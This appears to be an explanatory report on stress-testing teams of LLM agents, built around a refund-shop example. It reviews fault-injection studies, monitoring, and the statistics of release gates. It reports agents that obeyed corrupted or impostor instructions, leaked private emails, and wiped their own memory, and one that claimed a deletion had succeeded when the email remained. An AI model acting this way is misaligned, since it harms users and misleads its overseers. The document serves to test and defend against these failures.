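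Such attackers make results harder to compare. A stronger model or more attempts will usually find more weaknesses, so engineers should report the model and the number of attempts alongside the success rate. They should also report the most successful attack separately, because an average over many weak attacks can hide one that works every time. An attacker that fails in all of 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and a different attacker might do better.

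Two versions of the team may also face different attacks, which makes it unclear whether a change helped. Engineers can save each successful attack and replay it against both versions, then let the adaptive attacker search for new attacks on the version they plan to use.

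## Does a better design or a better model withstand the disturbances?

If tests show that the refund team overpays when a report loses a clause, its engineers can change how the agents check one another or pay for a stronger model. Published experiments support changing the design more than upgrading the model, but they rarely vary the design while keeping the tasks and the model the same.

### Fifteen faults in three teams

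Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, varied both the design and the model. They collected 15 types of fault from earlier studies:

| Source of the fault | Types of fault | Example in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan, missing essential information | The planner assigns a lookup to a tool that doesn't exist |
| Memory | Forgotten messages, overlong prompt | The verifier loses the start of the conversation |
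| Reasoning | Invented or false facts | The worker reports a refund that never happened |
| Tool use | Wrong tool, wrong values, wrong format | The worker looks up the wrong order number |
| Configuration | Confused roles, blind trust | The verifier's instructions tell it to accept every report |
| User's instructions | Contradictory request, vague request | The customer asks the shop to "sort it out" |
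| Communication | Repeated, looped or misdirected messages | The verifier receives the same report three times |

They injected these faults in three ways. For faults in configuration or the user's instructions, they changed a prompt before the run. For communication faults, a program repeated messages, returned them to the sender or sent them to unrelated agents, without changing the text. For the rest, an interceptor rewrote an agent's output before another agent or a tool received it. GPT-5-mini made the changes that required some understanding of the text, such as replacing a fact with a plausible false one.

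Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3:

| System | How the agents work | Tasks | Solved without faults (GPT-5) | Solved without faults (DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Agents work in sequence and share a pool of messages | 164 programming problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | A judge checks each answer and sends faulty ones back | 400 questions about tables | 87.0% | 78.3% |
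| Camel | An instructor and an assistant take turns | 251 purchases in a simulated web shop | 37.8% | 33.0% |

Design made a large difference when the agents received an unworkable plan. MetaGPT's robustness score fell to 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.90% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89% with both models. MetaGPT's later agents build on whatever plan they receive, but Table-Critic's judge can reject the result and start a correction. AgentChaos also did the most damage to a sequential team, MapCoder.

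MetaGPT coped better when the interceptor removed essential information from an agent's output. It scored over 90%, because later agents could find the missing information in the shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, scored about 67%. A direct copy of the evidence protected flat teams in the same way in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

These comparisons mix the effect of the design with that of the task. An unworkable plan may do more harm to a program, which has to pass every test, than to an answer about a table. A cleaner experiment would test MetaGPT with and without Table-Critic's judge on the same programming problems.

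Jia and colleagues also ran each task only once in each condition, so their scores include ordinary variation between runs. This matters most for Camel, which failed almost two-thirds of its tasks even without a fault. It scored between 61% and 77% for three very different faults: missing information, wrong values in tool calls and confused roles. Camel might score about the same if it repeated the tasks without any fault.

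None of the three designs coped well with bad instructions from the user. MetaGPT scored at most 13.7%, and Table-Critic scored between 16.67% and 40.52%. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" became a request to organise the data appropriately. No reviewer can reliably work out a requirement that the user never stated. Some agents noticed the problem but had no way to ask the user, so the refund team should be able to ask the customer questions.

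### When a stronger model helps and when it hurts

GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 when the interceptor put false facts into MetaGPT's messages, scoring 45.34% against 23.29%. According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 more often compared what it received with the original task, which was still in the shared pool. With roughly 150 tasks per model, chance would rarely produce a 22-point gap. The 12-point gap for unworkable plans is less certain because the study compares many faults.

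The result reversed when Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer without checking it, then inserted errors into the reasoning behind the answers. Table-Critic scored 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 but 6.32% with GPT-5. MetaGPT and Camel scored zero with both models under similar instructions.

Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to obedience. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the answers. Huang and colleagues had earlier found a consistent result, in which a role description rewritten to cause errors did more damage with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5. Table-Critic's results also fit this explanation. When the fault confused an agent's role, the system scored 91.05% with DeepSeek-V3 and 79.31% with GPT-5. However, when MetaGPT had the same fault, it scored slightly higher with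 GPT-5 than with DeepSeek-V3.

Obedience seems to explain only part of the gap. With DeepSeek-V3, Table-Critic's correction process started in 82% of runs, and 86% of those runs succeeded. With GPT-5, it started in 14% of runs, and only 44% of those succeeded. If GPT-5 had started a correction as often as DeepSeek-V3 but succeeded 44% of the time, its score would have been about 36%, half of DeepSeek-V3's. The few errors that GPT-5 challenged may have been unusually hard to correct.

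Another possible factor is that the errors apparently came from GPT-5-mini. Models from the same company tend to share mistakes, so GPT-5 may have found these errors more convincing than DeepSeek-V3 did. But GPT-5-mini also wrote the false facts for MetaGPT, and GPT-5 handled those better.

A few extra conditions would test the obedience explanation. Researchers could insert the same errors without the instruction to trust them. If GPT-5 then caught most of them, the instruction would explain why it had accepted them before. Researchers could also ask GPT-5 in a fresh conversation whether the accepted answers were correct, to find out whether it had recognised the errors and stayed silent. Giving DeepSeek-V3 the instruction without any errors would show whether it challenges correct answers just as often. The experiment also needs more than two models, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 differ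 in many ways besides strength and obedience.

The refund shop can protect itself without settling this question. Unlike the agents' reports, the verifier's standing instructions are a fixed text, so an ordinary program can compare them with the approved version before every run. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that guardrails written into the agents' instructions failed because attackers could manipulate the same text, while four defences outside the prompt reduced the overall attack success rate to 4.2%.

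### Why repeated messages do less harm than altered ones

MetaGPT scored above 93% for all three communication faults, while Zhou and colleagues found an 80.2% failure rate when they disturbed messages. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies disturbed messages in different ways. Jia and colleagues repeated, looped or misdirected them but left their content intact. MetaGPT's software drops duplicates, stops loops and gives each agent only the messages relevant to its role, so the agents didn't have to deal with these faults. The other two systems have no comparable message system, so the high score comes from only one design.

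When Jia and colleagues did change the content of messages, they classified the result as a planning or reasoning fault. The scores of 45.34% and 23.29% for false facts belong to this group and are a better guide to what would happen if the worker's report gave the earlier refund as $16.

Another study confirms that MetaGPT is vulnerable to damaged content. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) scrambled some of the MetaGPT agents' outputs before the next agent read them. Accuracy on tasks that involved writing programs with a graphical interface fell from 70.51% to 22.63%. The scrambling was severe, since it shuffled the words, deleted 60% of them or replaced 60% with random characters. A missing clause would be harder to notice but would leave the rest of the output usable.

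### Does reflection or size help a single agent?

Engineers could try having each agent review its own work before they add a separate reviewer, but in Gupta's comparison of two kinds of single agent, the kind that did this recovered from injected faults less often. ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures and revise their approach, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). They also made more extra tool calls after a fault, 1.8 on average compared with 1.2.

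Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but the evidence is weak. If simpler and more complex agents recovered equally well, chance would still produce a gap in recovery as large as the one observed about one time in eight. The experiment used only 20 tasks, with two runs of each in every condition.

Some of his other results are hard to reconcile. He reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. But in a separate test with a mixture of faults at the same level, the agents passed 96.25% of runs, almost the same as the 96.88% for undisturbed runs. He also identifies rate limits as the most harmful fault, but each type had only 80 runs, and rate limits caused only two more failures than the mixture.

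Paying more for a model didn't help in Gupta's tests either. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and succeeded slightly less often overall. Both models are now old, and both solved most of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

Iannillo and colleagues compared model size more closely by testing two versions of the same open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on faulty tools. The larger version kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It completed 91.1% of runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller version, although this difference could be due to chance. Most of the injected faults were permanent, which may explain why size didn't help. A more capable worker still can't learn about the $60 if the order database refuses every request.

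The agents ran in three frameworks, which withstood the faults to different degrees. The framework may matter more than the model's size, but Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. Neither their study nor Gupta's tested agents that check each other's work.

### Replacing an agent that fails

Lee and colleagues designed MA-Mesh, a system that adds checking and replacement to a team of agents. Every message passes through a program called a resilient proxy, which uses a language model to judge the sender's work against what other agents need from it. In the refund team, the verifier's proxy could reject a worker's report that didn't mention earlier refunds and ask the worker to try again. If the worker kept failing or didn't answer in time, a "meta-agent" would create a replacement with a rewritten role description.

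Lee and colleagues tested MA-Mesh under four kinds of disturbance. In the first, each agent had a 30% chance of being shut down. In two others, they scrambled either the prompts or the outputs of about 20% of agents. The last combined all three, each with a 20% chance of affecting an agent. At least one agent was affected in every run. The table shows accuracy on 21 tasks in writing programs with a graphical interface, averaged over three trials with GPT-4.1 mini.

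| System | No disturbance | Agents shut down | Prompts scrambled | Outputs scrambled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.51% | 7.39% | 21.62% | 22.63% | 0.00% |
| MetaGPT with challengers and an inspector | 68.05% | 4.46% | 19.30% | 47.37% | 1.59% |
| MetaGPT with MA-Mesh's proxies | Not reported | 66.86% | 56.90% | 59.09% | Not reported |
| MA-Mesh with its own workflow | 75.29% | 71.05% | 65.30% | 67.87% | 65.66% |

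The repairs in the second row, which Huang and colleagues proposed, helped with scrambled outputs, but an inspector can't repair a message that an agent never sent. On 20 web development tasks, however, the repairs raised accuracy with scrambled outputs only from 11.91% to 14.03%.

The third row gives the clearest evidence that the proxies help, because the system tested there keeps MetaGPT's pattern of collaboration. The full version of MA-Mesh also designs a new workflow for each task, so part of its advantage may come from the workflow.

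When agents shut down, simply restarting them provided much of the benefit of MA-Mesh, with an accuracy of 67.95% on the interface tasks compared with MA-Mesh's 71.05%. Replacing agents helped more when their instructions were at fault. In one test, a malicious prompt made agents write repetitive text until they ran out of time. Restarting them gave an accuracy of 43.88%, because they received the same prompt again, while MA-Mesh reached 66.65%.

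Lee and colleagues removed parts of MA-Mesh to find out which ones mattered. On the web tasks with scrambled outputs, the full system scored 54.12%, compared with 7.00% with checking alone, 9.75% with replacement alone and 8.89% with neither. Checking alone probably failed because the affected agent kept sending scrambled text, and replacement alone probably failed because nothing showed that the agent needed replacing.

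Replacing an agent can't remove a fault that lies outside it, such as a harness that shortens every long report.

### What the checks cost

Lee and colleagues report that MA-Mesh cost $0.170 and took 4.53 minutes, compared with $0.180 and 16.26 minutes for RTADev, another team of agents. MA-Mesh's total time is short partly because its workflow lets some agents work in parallel. They conclude that the proxies add minimal overhead, but checking and replacement accounted for $0.055 and 0.77 minutes of MA-Mesh's totals, adding 48% to the cost and 20% to the time of its own agents.

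The refund team would pay a few cents for these checks on every refund, including those without a fault. That is little compared with a $60 overpayment, but the extra model calls also create more opportunities for timeouts.

A stronger model may be most useful in the proxies that do the checking. When outputs were scrambled, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 3 Flash in the working agents raised accuracy from 67.87% to 79.08%, while making the same change only in the proxies raised it to 85.81%. When prompts were scrambled, upgrading the working agents helped slightly more. Lee and colleagues don't give fault-free scores for these combinations, so some of the gain may reflect better programming rather than greater robustness.

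With scrambled prompts, using GPT-5.4, the strongest checker, in the proxies raised accuracy from 65.30% to 75.27%, but it also raised the cost from $0.186 to $1.616 and the time from about 10 to 22 minutes.

A design that withstands disturbances better can still be less accurate overall. Lee and colleagues had the agents debate their answers on the web tasks instead of using the workflow MA-Mesh would normally choose. Under the combined disturbances, the debating team lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 10 for the usual workflow. But it started lower and finished at 44.45% against 49.76%, so comparing only the losses would favor the less accurate team.

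MA-Mesh also assumes that the proxies and the meta-agent are always available. The blind-trust experiment shows that even a running checker can do little good if someone has corrupted its instructions. The refund shop would therefore have to inject faults into its checkers as well as its working agents.

### Which design features have support from more than one study

*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) also supports using separate reviewers. It compared teams of programming agents and found that a team with a coder, a tester and a reviewer resisted malicious code best. Adding the reviewer required more model calls and didn't significantly improve accuracy.

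| Design feature | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs that filter duplicates and retry failed steps | Zhou and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | They miss plausible messages with wrong or missing content |
| A separate reviewer that can send work back | Huang and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* | It can obey corrupted instructions, and it adds model calls |
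| A shared record or a second path for evidence | Zhou and colleagues, Jia and colleagues | Both copies can contain the same error |
| Replacing a failing agent and rewriting its role | Lee and colleagues only | A new agent may meet the same fault |
| Simple agents instead of self-reflecting ones | Gupta only | The difference could be due to chance |

Two studies support a second path, but only Zhou and colleagues compared designs on the same tasks. The evidence for reviewers is broader, but it covers several kinds of reviewer, from a judge of finished answers to a proxy that reads every message.

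The results for stronger models are less consistent. Stronger models helped agents notice false facts and damaged text, but they made no measurable difference when tools kept failing and did much worse in the blind-trust test. A sensible first step for the refund team is an ordinary program that reads the refund history directly from the order database before each payment. This check would catch the missing $60 whichever model the verifier used, as long as the database was correct.

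## How does continuous evaluation differ from unit testing once before release?

The program that reads the refund history before each payment is easy to test on its own. Given a $140 order with an earlier $60 refund, it should return $80 every time. Checking this is a unit test, which compares the output of one component in isolation with a fixed expected result. The test takes a fraction of a second, and when it fails, the engineers know which component to repair.

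Passing a unit test doesn't show that the decision agent will use the program's answer, or that the answer will reach it in time. Engineers have to run the whole team of agents to find that out. Continuous evaluation means doing this throughout the life of the system, on a schedule and whenever something changes.

| | Unit test before release | Continuous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers test | One component, such as the duplicate filter | The whole team, including the messages between agents |
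| Expected result | The same answer every time | A success rate, such as the right sum in at least 95% of runs |
| Conditions | Chosen inputs, usually with everything else working | Normal runs, and runs with delays, damaged messages or attackers |
| How long a pass counts | Until somebody changes the component or the code it relies on | Until anything that affects the team changes, inside or outside the shop |

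The table combines two differences that are easy to confuse. Tests can cover one part or the whole system, and they can run once or repeatedly. Many software teams rerun their unit tests after every code change, while the shop could simulate the whole refund team only once, before launch. Repeated unit tests would catch a new bug in the duplicate filter but not a verifier that misreads a report. The single simulation might expose the verifier's mistake, but it couldn't reveal a problem that starts when the provider updates the model a month later.

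### What unit tests do well

Unit tests suit components that always give the same output for the same input. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) includes tools, memory and knowledge bases among these, and one of its sample tests checks whether a user can read another user's stored data. In the refund shop, engineers could check that the parser rejects a report without an amount, that the worker has no permission to pay, and that the filter lets only one of two identical messages through. Testing the filter by simulating the whole team would be slow, because duplicates may be rare in ordinary runs.

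Existing tests of AI agents leave much of the code unchecked. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 widely used agent systems, concentrating on the harness code that handles a model's output, for instance by turning a reply into a tool call. The systems' tests ran 44% of the lines of this code on average, from 5% in one system to 93% in another. The researchers also put small deliberate errors in the code, and the tests caught only 34% of them on average.

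Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which generates tests that follow the data formats and call order that parts of a harness require. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. It also detected 43 of a separate set of 250 past bugs, while the best existing generator detected two. Better tests of ordinary code can therefore find many bugs with few resources, but HarnessTester still missed most of the past bugs.

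According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), agent projects rely mostly on conventional regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. They test multi-step tool use and attacks through untrusted text much less systematically.

### Fixed answers and success rates

Because agents' results vary from run to run, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of agents to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass and fail unpredictably. It mentions one remedy, checking a relation between runs instead of an exact output. For example, rewording the customer's complaint about the grinder should change the agents' messages but not the $80.

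The other remedy is to count successes over many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 90%, and the agents get 18 of 20 refunds right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the result is inconclusive. The engineers need more runs before they approve or reject the new version.

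### Why the whole team needs a simulation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues for simulation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent's decision depends on earlier messages and events, so the agent may behave differently after several exchanges than it did at the start. Engineers cannot write a test for every possible history because there are far too many. In a simulation, the agents produce these histories themselves, and the engineers can watch an error spread.

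The institute recommends four stages of testing. Engineers start with simplified scenarios, move to a realistic but isolated copy, run a limited pilot with extra human supervision, and then deploy the system with monitoring. If results from two stages conflict, engineers should find out why before continuing. Close supervision during the pilot may hide coordination problems that appear when the supervisors step back.

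The Gradient Institute suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the copied shop overpays in 2% of refunds and the engineers choose a factor of three, they should plan for 6%. They could base the factor on earlier comparisons between the copy and the live shop. But if no failures occur in the simulation, the result is still zero, so the engineers first need to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

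### FLARE: searching for failures between agents

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures of whole teams of agents. It uses a language model to read a system's source code, write a specification of what each agent should do, and list the valid orders in which the agents can act. It then runs the team repeatedly while varying the agents' models, the randomness of their replies or their starting order. It becomes more likely to reuse variations that lead to new behaviour, a technique called coverage-guided fuzzing. Finally, two language-model agents compare the logs with the specification.

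The researchers tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code, built with the AutoGen framework. FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid paths between agents, compared with 87.4% for the best existing tool. It reported 56 failures specific to agent teams and five crashes, while the three existing tools found only crashes, two to six each.

In a team of agents that makes short videos, the director agent had to speak once to deliver the video and again to end the work, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the team kept looping. A test of the director alone would have missed this failure because the setting applied to the whole conversation.

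The number of failures FLARE reports depends partly on the model used as the judge. It rose from 56 to 67 when Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. Human reviewers found 61 of 64 parts of the specifications correct, but Hui and colleagues report no such check of the failures. Because FLARE also changes the agents' models, some failures might not occur in the version that developers use.

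High path coverage is also weak evidence that messages have the right content. A refund run in which the $60 is missing from the worker's report follows the same path as a correct one. FLARE doesn't inject delays, damaged messages or malicious agents, so the refund team would also need tests that do.

### Why a pass expires

When the whole team passes a test, the result applies only to the combination of models, prompts, tools and surroundings that was tested. According to the Gradient Institute, once engineers reword a prompt or add a tool, they are effectively testing a different agent. In the refund shop, a new instruction to keep reports short could lead the worker to leave out earlier refunds, even though no component has a bug.

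Changes made by other people can also make a passing test result out of date. The model's provider may update the model, or the payment service may change an error code. The courier's agent may start sending longer reports that the shop's harness cuts short. Customers may begin to return goods they bought with gift cards, and attackers may find a more convincing story. Bhardwaj gives the example of a support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% on Monday to 71% on Wednesday after an unannounced model update, though he doesn't cite a real case.

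*AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, part of an AWS customer guide, describes less obvious changes, which can include a required approval arriving late or another department changing the format of its data. The work then fails even though the agents' code is intact and every service responds.

The shop therefore needs to run its tests after every change its engineers make and also on a schedule. The scheduled tests can catch changes that nobody has told the engineers about, as long as the engineers keep the copy up to date.

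### What 100 runs without a failure prove

Suppose the refund team completes 100 independent runs without a wrong payment. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

For n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the shop handles 2,000 refunds a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 60 wrong payments every day, even though the test found none.

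| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

The limit holds only for the conditions that the engineers sampled. For example, they can't use 100 clean runs of simple refunds to judge how the system handles gift cards or damaged reports.

Injecting rare faults is more efficient than waiting for them to occur. If a report loses its last clause in one live refund in 1,000, 100 ordinary runs have only about a 10% chance of including such a loss. Engineers who inject the loss can test its effect in every run. If the agents then overpay in 30% of those runs, the engineers can estimate that this fault causes overpayment in 0.1% × 30% = 0.03% of live refunds, assuming the digital twin is realistic.

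### A testing cycle for the refund team

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault experiments at least monthly and holding quarterly "game days", when operations staff practise responding to failures they have caused on purpose. These intervals are advice from a vendor that sells a fault-injection service, and AWS gives no data to support them. Its other recommendation is easier to justify: before each experiment, engineers should write down which backup should start, how much worse the service may become and how long recovery may take.

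A shop that changes its agents twice every working day can't wait a month to find out whether a change caused harm. The table shows a possible cycle, assuming 20 working days, 30 nights and four releases a month, and a cost of $0.20 for one run of the four agents.

| When | What the engineers run | Runs each time | Runs a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Unit tests, then 50 clean runs and 20 runs with each of five faults | 150 | 6,000 | $1,200 |
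| Every night | 100 clean runs and 20 runs with each of 20 faults | 500 | 15,000 | $3,000 |
| After a nightly alarm (about 26 a month) | The suspected fault again | 100 | 2,600 | $520 |
| Every release | 300 clean runs and 300 runs with each of the three costliest faults | 1,200 | 4,800 | $960 |
| Every month | New attackers and combinations of faults | 2,000 | 2,000 | $400 |

The five faults to test after every change might be a missing last clause, a lost report, an old report, a late payment confirmation and a worker that lies about earlier refunds. The monthly tests could combine them, for example by delaying the payment confirmation while a malicious worker sends a false report.

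The total is 30,400 runs and $6,080 a month. Preventing about 100 overpayments of $60 each month would cover that cost. The cost per run matters most. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, but he assumes $5 to $15 for a complex run with a leading model. At three cents to $15 a run, the same cycle would cost about $900 to $456,000 a month.

### Setting the release gate

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version unless it meets a set threshold. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, suggest fixing limits on severe harm first and improving usefulness only within them. The refund team's gate could require no overpayments in 300 runs under each of the four conditions, which would rule out an overpayment rate above about 1% in each. It could also require the right sum without human help in at least 90% of clean runs, because otherwise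 a team that referred every customer to a person would pass.

Qi and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on catastrophic events in safety-critical uses. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3,000 runs without such an event, which would cost $600 per condition at the shop's prices.

A strict gate will also block some good versions. A version that overpays in only 0.2% of runs has a 45% chance of at least one overpayment in 300 runs. Rerunning the gate until a version passes would defeat its purpose, because a version that overpays in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The engineers should therefore decide in advance when a rerun is allowed.

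AWS and Qi and colleagues both recommend turning a live incident into a test that engineers repeat. Suppose the courier's agent sends a confirmation twice and the shop pays twice. The engineers would save the order, the messages and their timing, and first check that the old version still fails in the digital twin. If it doesn't, the twin lacks something that caused the incident. They would then need to replay the repaired version many times. If the error still occurs in 5% of runs, one replay has only a 5% chance of exposing it, and it takes about 60 replays to raise that chance to 95%.

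### Reducing the number of runs

Some changes are so harmful that a few runs reveal them. In sequential testing, engineers assess the evidence after every run and stop when it is strong enough. Suppose they want to know whether success has stayed at 90% or fallen to 80%. After s correct and f wrong refunds, they compute how much better the lower rate explains the results:

L = (0.8 ÷ 0.9)ˢ × (0.2 ÷ 0.1)ᶠ

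Testers reject the version if L reaches 18, accept it if L falls to about 0.105, and otherwise keep testing. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a fall from 90% to 80%. Five wrong refunds in a row would lead them to reject the version, and 20 correct ones in a row would lead them to accept it. Bhardwaj reports that this method reduced the number of trials by 78%. However, it only distinguishes 90% from 80%, so the release gate still needs its 300 runs.

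Engineers can also reuse recorded runs for testing. According to Bhardwaj, four of his six types of test, including checks that agents followed fixed rules, can work on recordings without new model calls. But a recording can't show how the agents would have reacted to a fault that didn't occur in it.

### False alarms in repeated tests

Suppose the team normally succeeds in 90% of runs under each of the 20 nightly faults, and the engineers raise an alarm for a fault when five or more of its 20 runs fail. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger the alarm for about 4.3% of the faults. The engineers will then get at least one false alarm on 59% of nights, and about 26 false alarms a month. Staff who investigate them all may soon start ignoring real alarms.

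The second stage in the cycle reduces these false alarms. After an alarm, the engineers test only the suspected fault again, with 100 new runs. If this second test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one false alarm a month remains. The second test must leave out the first 20 runs, because they triggered the alarm and would bias the result.

Small nightly samples also miss many real declines. The five-failure rule detects a fall from 90% to 60% on 95% of nights, but a fall to 80% on only 37%. A lasting decline will probably show up within a few nights, and the engineers can combine a week's results. They should compare the team with a fixed earlier version as well as with last week's version. Otherwise, a team that gets slightly worse every week might never trigger an alarm.

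### Monitoring the live team

Simulated tests cover only the situations engineers have put into the digital twin, so the shop also needs to monitor real refunds. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained small neural networks on more than 2,000 normal runs of each of several agent teams. The networks learn the usual pattern of running times, tool use and text, and raise an alarm when a run doesn't fit it.

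The combined detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs but also flagged 26.7% of normal ones, averaged over seven failure scenarios in teams of agents built on the CrewAI platform. It took 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model judge took more than eight seconds, so it could check a refund before the shop pays. When an attacker had planted false information in the agents' stored data, the detector's accuracy was 47.7%, no better than guessing. Having a language model review the alarms reduced false alarms by about 60%.

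These tests used logs that the researchers generated, half of them faulty. In a live shop, where most refunds are normal, most alarms would be false. A single alarm would therefore be weak evidence of a fault, but a rise in the share of flagged refunds from 27% to 40% overnight would be a good reason to run extra tests in the copy. Solomon and colleagues also found that the monitor needed retraining after some changes, such as replacing a tool.

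### Tuning the team to known scenarios

A fixed list of faults becomes less informative with use, just as a fixed list of attacks does. The engineers might fix the missing $60 by telling the verifier to always ask about earlier refunds. But the agents could still pay too early if a report loses a different clause, such as the requirement that the courier first confirm the damage.

This is a serious objection to using the nightly score to measure safety, but not to keeping the old scenarios. They are meant to ensure that repaired faults don't return, and they can do that even if the engineers know them. The shop needs a second set of scenarios to estimate how the team handles unfamiliar faults. Qi and colleagues recommend hidden tests, regular replacements and randomly varied scenarios. For example, the interceptor could remove a random clause each time instead of always removing the last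 one.

If the team passes far more runs in the known scenarios than in equally difficult hidden ones, say 97% against 80%, the repairs are probably too narrow. The people who write the hidden scenarios should report only the overall score. Once they reveal a scenario so that engineers can repair the team, they should move it to the known set and write a new one. The Gradient Institute also recommends that testers who attack the system work independently of its developers, or at least have incentives to find real problems, because developers have deadlines to meet.

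Hidden scenarios also have limits. Each time the engineers use hidden scores to choose between versions, they tune the team of agents slightly to those scenarios. The people who write the scenarios may also overlook the same dangers as the developers, so new live incidents are especially valuable.

### Does continuous testing reduce live failures?

None of these works measures whether continuous testing reduces failures in live use. AWS offers recommendations without results, and the Gradient Institute bases its argument on the nature of agent teams. Hui and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues count the problems their tools found. Solomon and colleagues measure how well a monitor recognises failures they had produced themselves.

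Finding and fixing bugs plausibly prevents some live failures, and the 69 bugs that developers confirmed support this for harness code. But the number of bugs found doesn't show how many customers they would have affected. A team could fix dozens of bugs that almost never occur and still miss the one that causes most of its overpayments.

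## Should the disturbances be run in a simulator or in the live system?

Chaos engineers traditionally prefer to run disturbances in the live system. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a summary of the method from 2019, states that only real traffic reliably shows how requests travel through a service. A simulator includes only the conditions an engineer thought to add. The live refund shop already has the courier's actual agent, a payment service under its usual Monday load, and employees who change orders while the agents are working on them.

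Live experiments can start small. Basiri and colleagues describe a range from stopping one program in a staging environment, where engineers try out software before release, to automated experiments on a small fraction of live traffic. Engineers are responsible for limiting the harm an experiment can do, which they call its blast radius. In O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, chaos engineers report that some experiments meant for a small share of users still set off cascading failures and reached more people than intended. They had to make an emergency stop, which prevented a much larger crisis.

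Stopping the experiment works well for a video service, because a viewer whose video fails to start can try again a minute later. It helps the refund team less, because it can't undo a bank transfer, an email that a customer has read, or the deletion of a record that had no backup. A malicious test agent could also deceive parties outside the shop, for example by persuading the courier's agent to reveal a customer's address.

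### Two weeks in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what live testing can reveal and what harm it can do. Its six agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. Each ran on its own virtual machine, could rewrite its own instructions, and talked with people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Every agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

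The study describes 11 cases in detail. The table shows five of them, with an estimate of what a simulator would have needed to reveal the same failure.

| What happened | What the agent did | What a simulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret | It wiped its own email set-up and reported success, but the email was still in the provider's mailbox | Separate records for the agent's mail program and the provider's mailbox |
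| A researcher urgently asked for a list of other people's emails | It sent 124 records, then the text of nine emails | A realistic mailbox and a persuasive stranger |
| An impostor used the owner's name in a new private channel | It deleted its memory files and accepted a new administrator | A chat service that handles names and channels as Discord does |
| A researcher told two agents to keep answering each other | They exchanged messages for at least nine days | Runs that last for days |
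| An impostor asked an agent to spread a false accusation | It emailed everyone on its contact list | Simulated recipients |

Shapira and colleagues argue that simulators restrict agents to interactions that designers can specify and score in advance. One episode supports this argument, because a designer would probably not have thought to simulate it. After wiping its email set-up, the agent Ash described the incident on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

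Running the tests in a live system also caused problems. Ash named six researchers in a public document without their consent, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software. The false accusation, which the researchers tested after the two weeks, reached real people within minutes. The virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, but the agents could still send email and post in public.

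The study doesn't show that these failures required a live system, because nobody repeated the tests in a simulator. Most of the failures began with a message from a researcher, which copies of Discord and the email service could have carried just as well. In one case, the researchers filled a mailbox with invented personal data, a method common in simulators. The agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number and bank details. The test exposed the weakness without revealing anyone's real details.

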